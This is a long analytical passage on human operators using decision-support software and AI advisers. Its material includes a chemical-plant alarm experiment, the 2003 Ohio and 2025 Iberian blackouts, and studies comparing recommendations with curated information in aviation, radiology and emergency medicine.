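The first program is an influence diagram, a network of possible faults, measurements, actions and outcomes. Its designers used expert knowledge, including the physical equations for the equipment, to set how likely each fault makes each reading. The program works backwards from the readings, *e*, to the probability of each possible fault, *h*. It then gives each action, *a*, a score:

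expected utility of *a* = Σ *P*(*h* given *e*) × *U*(*a*, *h*),

where *U* is the value of taking that action if that fault is the real one. Suppose the tank's pressure reading is falling, with an 80% probability that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 20% probability that the gauge is faulty. Switching to the backup is worth 90 in the first case and 60 in the second, while waiting is worth 0 and 100. Switching scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 and waiting scores 20, so the program recommends switching. The diagram covers several time steps, because the plant's present state depends on its earlier ones.

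The operator then sees the likely cause and a shortened procedure that fits the current situation. Some steps require an exact number, such as how far to open a valve. A second program supplies these numbers. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Here the score was higher the closer the plant stayed to its target values.

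The influence diagram also calculates a range of acceptable settings. If the second program's number falls outside that range, the operator sees only the range. This guards against a wild recommendation, but it cannot help if the diagram has identified the wrong fault.

The developers trained a separate reinforcement-learning program for each kind of problem in the experiment. The results therefore show how people use advice about faults that the designers foresaw, but a real plant can also develop faults that nobody included in the diagram.

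### What the advice changed

In both easier faults, Group 4 reacted and recovered much faster than Group 3 (all p < 0.001) and had fewer alarms. In the second fault, its settings were also more accurate (p = 0.001) and the consequences less serious (p = 0.004). Error rates did not differ significantly in either fault. Group 4 was faster partly because the adviser could identify a fault before the first alarm, and the researchers timed everyone from the start of the fault.

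In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). Its error rate did not differ significantly from Group 3's (p = 0.176).

One reason may be that a person could not follow the advice quickly enough. When Abbas and colleagues let the program control the cooling, the setting rose and fell continually. An operator who copies such numbers by hand is always slightly behind, and falls further behind when alarms keep interrupting. Abbas and colleagues suggest that in such cases, either the program should control the process once the operator has agreed, or the operator should control it manually.

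A supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm during the flood, but Amazu and colleagues found that none of them kept their attention on it. Many people in Group 4 preferred the ordinary procedures to the AI, and some used the AI only when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI. They may have mistaken the AI's shortened version of a procedure for a different instruction.

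Advice on which procedure to use may be easier to follow than a stream of changing numbers. Abbas and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students handled faults in a nuclear plant. Software that identified the right procedure reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

### How firm the results are

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success. For the first fault, the estimates from both models were 94% or higher in every group.

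| Estimated chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fault, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Second fault, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The two models give different results for the alarm flood. In the Bayesian network, the chance of success is highest with coloured alarms and paper procedures, and each later addition lowers it, whereas in the logistic regression each addition raises it. The regression seems to have treated the group number as a quantity, with a single coefficient for each step from Group 1 to Group 4. That favours a steady trend and makes a peak at Group 2 hard to detect, so the Bayesian network is probably the better guide here.

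Even so, the network's figures correspond to only about 5 successes among 22 people in Group 1, 12 among 23 in Group 2, and 6 or 7 among 21 in Group 4. The researchers compared each group only with the one before it, so they did not test whether Group 2 did better than Group 4, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper's tables contain 96 tests. If none of the tools made any difference, about five tests would still give p < 0.05 by chance. A strict correction would require p to be below about 0.0005. The AI's effects on reaction and recovery time in the easier faults meet that threshold, but the p-value for the lower error rate with coloured alarms is far above it. The coloured-alarm result is plausible and fits what went wrong at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, but it needs testing in a larger trial.

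In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was also the best predictor of failure. This doesn't prove that removing alarms would prevent failures, because a reactor that is already overheating sets off more alarms.

### Lower workload and weaker awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared two groups, 47 participants in total, one with the AI and one without. These appear to be Groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment. The AI group found the work less demanding and acted faster, but the overall consequences for the plant were nearly the same. The AI group also scored lower on two measures of situational awareness, which is how well an operator understands what the plant is doing and what will happen next. The paper's detailed results and discussion report this drop, but its abstract and conclusion state that awareness rose.

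The fall in scores may not be real, because the two groups did not answer quite the same questions. For one measure, according to Amazu and colleagues, researchers asked participants without the AI which of two alarms they should check first and why, but asked those with the AI what its advice was about. A lower score could reflect a harder or less familiar question.

Pupil measurements support the finding on workload. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* that participants with the AI had smaller pupils (p = 0.0029). Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. Less effort is welcome if the software has taken over tedious searching, but it could also mean that the operator has stopped following the plant closely.

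Abbas and colleagues warn of over-reliance on the AI, but the experiment could not measure it properly. Researchers planted errors in the advice in the trials with doctors in Pakistan, but not in this experiment, so it could not show whether participants would have followed a wrong recommendation. Within the AI group, people who followed the suggested settings more closely had better awareness scores on one measure, but they may have been more attentive to begin with.

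Experienced operators might behave differently from students with less than an hour's training. They could recognise the critical alarm without colours and would be better placed to notice bad advice. The students also knew that something would go wrong within minutes, whereas a real operator may watch a stable plant for weeks. The groups were so small that a single extra failure changes a group's error rate by nearly five percentage points, so accidents could affect the results. One participant shut down the plant while trying to close a diagram, because the "Close" and "Emergency Shutdown" buttons were both blue.

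### An AI assistant at a Texas refinery

Honeywell, which makes industrial control systems, has tested an AI assistant with operators at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports the results from a talk that Thomas Klein, a control engineer at the refinery, gave at Honeywell's user conference. The figures therefore come from the companies themselves, and the pilot had no comparison group.

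The assistant covers a coker, a unit that heats heavy oil to break it into lighter products. A drop in steam pressure can stop the unit's compressor and shut the unit down. Klein said the software predicted such drops 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which could give operators time to decide which less important equipment to cut off from steam. Operators had acted on at least two of its warnings. Klein did not say how many warnings were false or how many drops the software missed, so the share of warnings that were correct is unknown.

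Two other models were each right about 75% of the time, but only one proved useful. The refinery dropped the model that predicted the level in the coker's drums, because when to switch drums also depended on conditions the model did not cover. The model that predicted when to clean the heater tubes was more successful. The tubes need cleaning every 28 to 30 days and the prediction updates every two hours, so staff have plenty of time to compare it with their own judgement.

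Alarm guidance, the part closest to the formaldehyde experiment, uses past alarms, earlier responses and plant diagrams to recommend what to do. It covers more than 300 measurement and control points. TotalEnergies' experts approved the guidance before operators used it, so most of the checking happens when nobody is in a hurry. Klein considered it most valuable for new operators, and the refinery is still evaluating it. In an alarm flood, an operator would probably still have to choose which alarm's guidance to read first.

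## Grid operators in the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped without the operators' knowledge, so they received no alarms. Less than two hours later, a blackout began that cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. On 28 April 2025, a similar number lost power in Spain and Portugal after the voltage rose so quickly that, in the last minute before the blackout, only automatic equipment could have responded.

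### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts FirstEnergy's last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it until its buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct measurements, and operators could still control equipment through it. But they relied on alarms to know which of its many screens to check, and FirstEnergy had no signal to warn them that the alarm program had failed.

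At 14:41 the computer running the program failed. A backup took over, but the stalled program transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally updated every one to three seconds then took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, which could easily be mistaken for a steady grid.

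The failed computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who had restarted the main one by 15:08. Their checks showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms had returned, and the operators did not know that the alarms had stopped. The two groups first discussed the alarms at 15:42, when an operator called to say that nothing seemed to be updating.

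### The regional model

A second organisation should have been able to warn FirstEnergy. MISO, which oversaw the reliability of the grid across much of the Midwest, had a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid to work out the voltages and power flows everywhere. Such programs typically look for the state *x* that minimises

Σ (*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*))² / *σᵢ*²,

where *zᵢ* is a measurement, *hᵢ*(*x*) is what the model predicts for it and *σᵢ* is the measurement's usual error. MISO used the result for contingency analysis, which checks whether the grid is "N-1 secure", meaning that it could lose any one line or generator without overloading the rest.

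If the model includes a line that is out of service, no state fits the measurements well. This happened at 12:15, when the model had the wrong status for a line in Indiana. To fix it, an analyst turned off the timer that ran the program every five minutes. The analyst corrected the status and had good results by 13:07, but forgot to turn the timer back on and went to lunch.

Someone noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed outside MISO's area. That line was still marked as working in the model, and an operator mistakenly confirmed that it was. MISO did not get a good result until 15:41, and the program returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. MISO received signals from FirstEnergy's failing lines, but they appeared as changes in individual switches, so staff had to look up which line was affected.

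### Why silence seemed normal

FirstEnergy's operators had other sources of information. At 14:32 the neighbouring company AEP telephoned about a shared line that had briefly disconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of the disconnection. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, FirstEnergy replied that it had received no alarm and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its correct reading as a "fluke".

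This was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. The operators took the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing had happened, and for a time they gave it more weight than a correct report from people who could see the other end of the line.

Staff at the Perry nuclear plant also called to report voltage spikes and warned at 15:46 that their generator was close to shutting down. A tree-trimming crew called to say they had seen a line hit a tree but named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's operators thought the trouble was elsewhere: "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

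According to the Task Force, the main reason for the operators' delay was that they rarely shared these clues. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one worked across the hall. The control room also lacked the large wall map that many others had, which might have shown several failures in one area.

A monitoring program could alert operators when no alarm has arrived for an improbably long time. If alarms arrive at random, averaging six an hour, the probability of receiving none for *t* hours is e^(−6*t*), or 5% for half an hour and 0.25% for a full hour. A simpler method is to send a test alarm every minute and have a separate device sound if one fails to arrive.

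*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. That is fair for the untrimmed trees and the lack of training, and also for the alarm processor, because it had failed before.

### The time available in Ohio

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
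|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt (MW) generator shuts down | Nobody tests what a further failure would do |
| 14:14 | Voltages are already falling | Alarms stop |
| 15:05 | First major line fails, at 44% of its emergency rating | Operators are unaware |
| 15:32 | Second line fails, at 88% | Calls about odd readings come in within minutes |
| 15:41 | Third line fails, at 93% | An operator reports the computer fault a minute later |
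| 16:05:57 | A fourth line disconnects and the cascade begins | FirstEnergy has not declared an emergency |

The first three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees while carrying less than their emergency ratings. A program that compared the load on each line with its limit would therefore have given no warning of the first failure. But after that failure the grid was no longer N-1 secure, and under the reliability rules FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore that security. With a working alarm or contingency analysis, the operators would have known the grid was insecure an hour before the cascade.

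They could then have cut off some customers to reduce the load on the remaining lines. In the Task Force's simulations, cutting 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line in service. By 16:05 it would have taken a cut of 1,500 MW, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load that afternoon. Few operators would make such a cut on a day they believed to be normal.

The operators still had 24 minutes to act when they began to understand the situation at 15:42, but FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send people out to operate most of the switches. AEP had meanwhile asked for a 350 MW cut in power trades across the area, but such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes, and this one would have done little for the overloaded line. Better information would have been most useful soon after 15:05, when there was still time for slow measures.

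### Voltage and reactive power

The problem in the Iberian blackout was excess voltage. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid, and too much of it damages equipment. Europe's main lines run at about 400 kilovolts (kV).

Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. A local surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it. Each conductor of a power line produces a net amount of roughly

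*V*²*B* − *I*²*X*,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. A lightly loaded line carries little current, so it produces a surplus and the voltage rises. To bring it down, operators can connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

Power stations can also absorb reactive power. In Spain, large conventional plants had to adjust how much they absorbed according to the voltage, but wind and solar farms absorbed a fixed proportion of their output. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, gives their setting as a power factor between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a farm absorbs about 20 units of reactive power for every 100 units of ordinary power. When the farm cuts its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, which raises the voltage even if the voltage is already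 too high.

### The half hour before the Iberian cascade

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The panel found that the blackout resulted from a combination of weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage, not a single cause.

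The first serious disturbance was an oscillation from 12:03 to 12:08, in which power and voltage rose and fell about every 1.6 seconds. A slower oscillation, repeating about every five seconds, involved the wider European grid from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure by reducing exports from Spain to France, reconnecting power lines, and switching the direct-current link between the countries to a constant flow.

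The oscillations died down, but the measures also raised the voltage. Lower exports reduced the current on the lines, and the reconnected lines produced reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Staff had to switch reactors by hand, which took time, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

A better display would have been most likely to help in the ten minutes after 12:22, but the main readings were reassuring. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the voltage had settled below 420 kV by 12:32, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV. Operators would have needed to see how little capacity was left to absorb reactive power, and how strongly the voltage reacted each time they switched equipment. The panel recommends showing the remaining capacity in real time.

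There had been earlier signs in south-west Spain, where, according to EPRI, the voltage rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes on 22 April and fell by a similar amount two days later. Operators could perhaps also have started hydroelectric plants. Many of these start quickly and can control voltage, whereas gas plants take too long to start. EPRI found no public explanation of why operators did not use them. Two large power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which used the panel's interim findings. Both companies have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's choices.

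The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, but they don't show that operators with a better display would have used the available reserves in time. In Ohio, the operators didn't know that lines had failed, and the right response would have been fairly clear if they had. In Spain, the operators would have had to act against a danger that had never caused a blackout in Europe, while every official limit was being met.

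### Ninety seconds

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | The voltage starts to rise as wind and solar farms reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
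| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. According to Digital Substation, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, about 90 seconds after the voltage began to rise. The next large disconnection after Granada came just 19 seconds later. An operator would have needed most of that time to read an alarm and locate the loss.

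Automatic reactors could have started to respond in the minute before the Granada trip. The panel recommends them, and The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* reports that the panel wants automatic voltage control because it is faster than human operators. A reactor that responded to every dip and peak during an oscillation would switch on and off repeatedly and could make the swings worse, so the controls would have to ignore brief changes but still respond quickly enough to a rise like the one at 12:32.

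### Protection that acted when it should not have

Generators have automatic protection that disconnects them when the voltage is too high. A limit that is too high or a delay that is too long can damage the plant, while a limit that is too low or a delay that is too short can disconnect a plant that the grid needs. The panel found that many plants in Spain had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. Some disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, and some had no delay to let a brief peak pass.

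Spain's rules left little room for such errors. They allowed the grid to run at up to 435 kV but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and argues that it was only required to prepare for the loss of any one element. It also cites simulations in which the blackout does not happen if conventional plants absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power companies, but the panel also found fault with the protection settings and the conventional plants.

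The Granada disconnection shows how hard it can be to call one of these actions wrong. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) gives the voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer as 417.9 kV, which was within limits. But EPRI thinks the voltage on the other side, where the plants connect, was probably too high. Transformers like this can adjust their ratio to keep the voltage on that side steady, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, and the voltage was rising too fast for that. If so, the protection may have acted correctly to protect the plants' equipment and still have helped to bring down the grid.

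Protection also started the final cascade in 2003. The relay on the fourth Ohio line divided voltage by current, because a low result usually means a short circuit. Shortly before the relay acted, the voltage was 90.8% of normal and the line was carrying 120% of its rated current, so the ratio was 0.908 / 1.2 = 0.76 of its value at normal voltage and full load. The ratio dropped further when a neighbouring line failed, and the relay disconnected the fourth line, which was overloaded but had no short circuit.

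Spain and Portugal had another automatic defence, which disconnects customers when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. It worked as designed on 28 April but could not stop the collapse, and it may have raised the high voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. Like the market circuit breakers that paused only futures in 2010, it protected against one kind of failure while another continued.

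### What misleads algorithms on a power grid

Major blackouts are rare, and the right response to one can be wrong for another. Disconnecting customers would have helped in Ohio in 2003, when voltage was low, but may have done harm in Spain in 2025, when it was high. A program trained mostly on blackouts like Ohio's could recommend the wrong action, with high confidence, in one like Spain's.

According to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, the oscillations before the blackout met none of the criteria for a reportable incident. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but only periods longer than 30 seconds count. If researchers used official incident records to label training data, they would mark the half hour before the blackout as normal operation.

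Small generators are another difficulty, because grid operators cannot see most rooftop solar panels. They see only net demand, which is what customers use minus what their panels produce. If an area uses 1,000 MW and its panels supply 300 MW, operators see a demand of 700 MW. If the panels then disconnect, demand appears to jump by 300 MW, as though people had switched on more appliances. In Spain, net demand in local networks rose by about 317 MW shortly before the cascade. The expert panel attributes part of this rise to rooftop solar, based partly on data that two manufacturers supplied afterwards.

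EPRI reports that after a blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner had to send people door to door to collect records from thousands of solar installations. In Spain, high-resolution measurements were missing for many of the devices that disconnected early in the cascade, and the panel had trouble getting good data from several companies. Developers who want to train software on these events therefore lack data for some of the most important seconds.

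Models can also be wrong about how equipment behaves. On the evening of 27 April, a generator in southern Spain scheduled to help control voltage became unavailable. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but decided after security assessments in the morning that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica says all its analyses showed that the grid met the security criteria. But checking whether the grid can withstand any single failure cannot reveal that many plants will disconnect at nearly the same voltage.

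Treating failures as independent makes this danger look negligible. If nine plants each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of disconnecting in a given minute, the chance of all nine disconnecting independently would be 10⁻²⁷. The real probability was far higher because high voltage could cause all of them to disconnect. In Brazil in 2023, operators had models that misrepresented wind and solar equipment, and they did not know the risk. The failure of one line then set off a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people.

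The operators' own actions can also make an assessment out of date. Security programs typically run every 5 or 10 minutes, but staff in Spain carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions on the morning of the blackout. If those actions were spread evenly from 9:00, there was about one every two minutes, so each assessment could be several actions behind.

### AI assistants for grid operators

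Control rooms already use many decision-support tools, including contingency analysis and programs that test whether the grid would remain stable after a fault. EPRI notes that the reports it reviewed do not cover which of these tools Spain's operators had or how well they worked that day, so it is hard to judge what an AI assistant would have added.

Assistants that recommend actions on the grid still seem to be mostly at the research stage. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project, is developing them for the people who run electricity, railway and air-traffic networks. The French grid operator RTE has organised a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs keep a simulated grid working by switching lines and changing generator output.

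One edition, in 2021, also required the programs to call for human help when they predicted they would fail. Each call used up part of a limited "attention budget", so a program that called constantly would have none left when it needed help. This is a sensible way to discourage false alarms, but because the budget only stood in for an operator, it could not show whether a person would understand the call, believe it and find a solution in the time left.

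Tests with working operators would need to include the conditions that caused trouble in Ohio and Spain, such as a frozen data feed, a line with the wrong status in the model, or several hundred megawatts of solar power that operators cannot see. An assistant that relied on MISO's model in 2003 would have had no valid picture of the grid for most of the afternoon, and the most useful thing it could have done was tell the operators so.

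## Giving people selected information instead of a recommendation

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators lacked facts more than advice. Some researchers think that this is true of people making many urgent decisions, and that software should therefore select and order information and leave the choice to the person. They hypothesize that curating information keeps most of the speed and accuracy of a recommendation but does less harm when the software is wrong.

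Suppose that when the software is right, curation improves a person's score by *b* points less than a recommendation would. When the software is wrong, curation does *h* points less harm. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, curation gives the better average result when

*eh* > (1 − *e*)*b*, which means *e* > *b* / (*b* + *h*).

With *b* at 5 and *h* at 20, curation is better only if the software is wrong more than 20% of the time. Curation can therefore do far less harm per error and still be the worse choice when the software is very accurate, unless the rare errors are disasters that don't show up in an average.

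### Pilots and ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift. Wing and tail stalls call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot needs to know where the ice is. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two aids on 27 pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing what to do about it, and nine had neither.

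*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, gives more detail. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, with ice on the wings in eight, ice on the tail in eight and no ice in the other four. The aid's information was accurate 70% of the time. Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid. With one, they stalled in 18% of cases when the information was accurate and 89% when it was not.

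Those figures do not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information reduced performance more with the command display. This supports the claim that giving selected information does less harm than giving a recommendation. However, when the information was wrong, pilots with either display performed worse than unaided pilots. A pilot who believes the ice is on the wings when it is on the tail will choose the wrong response even without a command.

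If the stall rates held across all the encounters, the aids did more harm than good overall, because

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%,

compared with 30% for no aid at all. An aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time to break even. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, attribute such failures partly to operators knowing only a system's overall reliability, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case.

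Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work, including medicine and process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, however, suggest that a command may be better when a pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of a wrong action. With only nine pilots in each group, the experiment was too small to establish when commands are better than status displays.

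### What 18 experiments have in common

Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, which is 1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse.

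The average correlation was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation had failed and people had to take over. In the six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that choose an action, the correlations were 0.68 and −0.90. Moving from automated analysis to automated choice therefore seems to bring the largest gain in routine work and the largest loss after a failure.

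This fits the idea that curation is safer, but counts against the idea that it lowers performance only slightly when the software works. A rank correlation cannot show the size of the loss, because a loss of one point and a loss of 20 produce the same ranking. The −0.90 also appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure performance after a failure. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

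The kind of failure also matters. The meta-analysis measured what people did after the automation had stopped working completely, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003. A doctor shown a wrong diagnosis faces a different problem, because the software still appears to work. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt more generally that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they consider essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles by observing those systems.

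### X-rays and patient histories

A recommendation may also fail to help because it repeats what the person already knows. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI program's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the program used.

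The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the program's, but on average they came no closer to the standard set by five chest specialists. Seeing the patient's history brought them 4.0% closer. The program improved their assessments when it was confident that a disease was absent, but worsened them when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example of the second error, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI's estimate, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 3. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow, so it should multiply them by only 1.2, giving 2.4 to 1, or 71%. A radiologist who treats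 it as independent gets 6 to 1, or 86%.

A persistent cough, by contrast, is news. It makes pneumonia a more likely cause of the shadow, and its absence makes cancer more likely.

The patient history may have helped less than it appears to, because the five specialists had also seen it, and radiologists who read the same notes may have agreed with them more for that reason alone. The experiment is also an imperfect test of selected information against a recommendation, because no machine selected the history and the AI gave probabilities without proposing a decision. It supports the narrower conclusion that giving people a missing fact can help more than giving them a second opinion on facts they already have. Both additions slowed radiologists, the AI by 4% and the history by more.

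Another radiology experiment shows why tests of how wrong AI advice affects doctors need a group without AI. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared three conditions: a plain AI prediction, an aid that retrieves images for comparison, and no AI. Doctors with AI did much worse on the cases it got wrong, but so did doctors who had no AI, so those cases were probably just harder.

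### Injured children and a running clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, made a direct comparison under time pressure. They recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems and based 12 short simulations on real cases of injured children. In each simulation, a recorded voice reported the ambulance crew's information and then the examination findings. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

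In some cases, participants had no AI. In others, a simulated AI display collected the findings as a voice reported them, and marked abnormal values and changes in vital signs. In a third set of cases, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
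|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

Only the version with recommendations was significantly better than no AI. The two AI displays did not differ significantly, and neither changed how long decisions took. On its face, this is evidence for giving recommendations.

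Chance, or greater attention from clinicians who expected a recommendation, may explain part of the advantage of showing one. In a third of the decisions that were due to have a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. Answers that clinicians settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time in the version with recommendations and 55% of the time with information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. The 64% is inflated because it excludes wrong answers that clinicians changed later, but only 16 decisions went from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared.

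Recommendations are difficult to time in emergencies. In about half of the decisions, clinicians gave a first answer before they heard any examination findings. A recommendation that waits for complete data may come after the decision, while an early one is based on less information. A display that organises facts as they arrive avoids this problem. Eighteen clinicians said they took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them, and some worried about the legal consequences of overruling the AI.

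### Miller's proposal

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes evaluative AI, a form of decision support between a plain display and a recommendation. The person suggests a hypothesis, and the software shows the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia might see that fever supports the idea and a clear X-ray counts against it, and could then ask the same about a blood clot in the lung. The software may help narrow the options, but it does not have to pick one.

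Miller argues that people who receive a recommendation tend to fixate on it and stop considering alternatives. Explaining the recommendation may not help, because it directs their attention to the machine's reasoning instead of the patient's illness. Miller says experts use intuition to find a few likely explanations and then test each one, so software should supply the evidence for those tests.

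The proposal is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. That excludes most triage and responding to an alarm flood. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, adds that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may therefore prefer a recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test, with 302 members of the public. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature of a house supported a price range:

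weight of evidence = log [*P*(feature, given this range) / *P*(feature, given any other range)].

If 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do, a fireplace is evidence for the "high" price range, with a weight of log 3. A negative weight is evidence against a range. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, while another saw the evidence for all three ranges and no recommendation.

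| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for every range |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw all the evidence followed fewer of the model's errors and took about as long. They also scored better on a measure that rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people less likely to follow the model.

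Without a recommendation, people's accuracy fell by 6.6 points when the model was right. It rose by at most 20.6 points when the model was wrong, because some people who rejected the model's answer will have chosen another wrong one. By the formula at the start of this section, the break-even error rate is therefore at least 6.6 / (6.6 + 20.6), or 24%. With a model that was wrong less often than that, the recommendation would probably have produced more correct answers.

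A later experiment fits this estimate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the public whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, not far above that break-even point, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who only received a recommendation took 28.9. Over 60 decisions in a shift, that would add about 20 minutes.

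Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before they answered "yes". Their measure, the criterion, is

*c* = −½[*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false alarm rate)],

where *Z* converts a rate into standard deviations. Someone who finds 84% of the real themes and wrongly reports 16% of the false ones has a criterion of 0. Someone who finds 69% and wrongly reports 7% is equally good at telling them apart but more reluctant to say "yes", with a criterion of 0.5.

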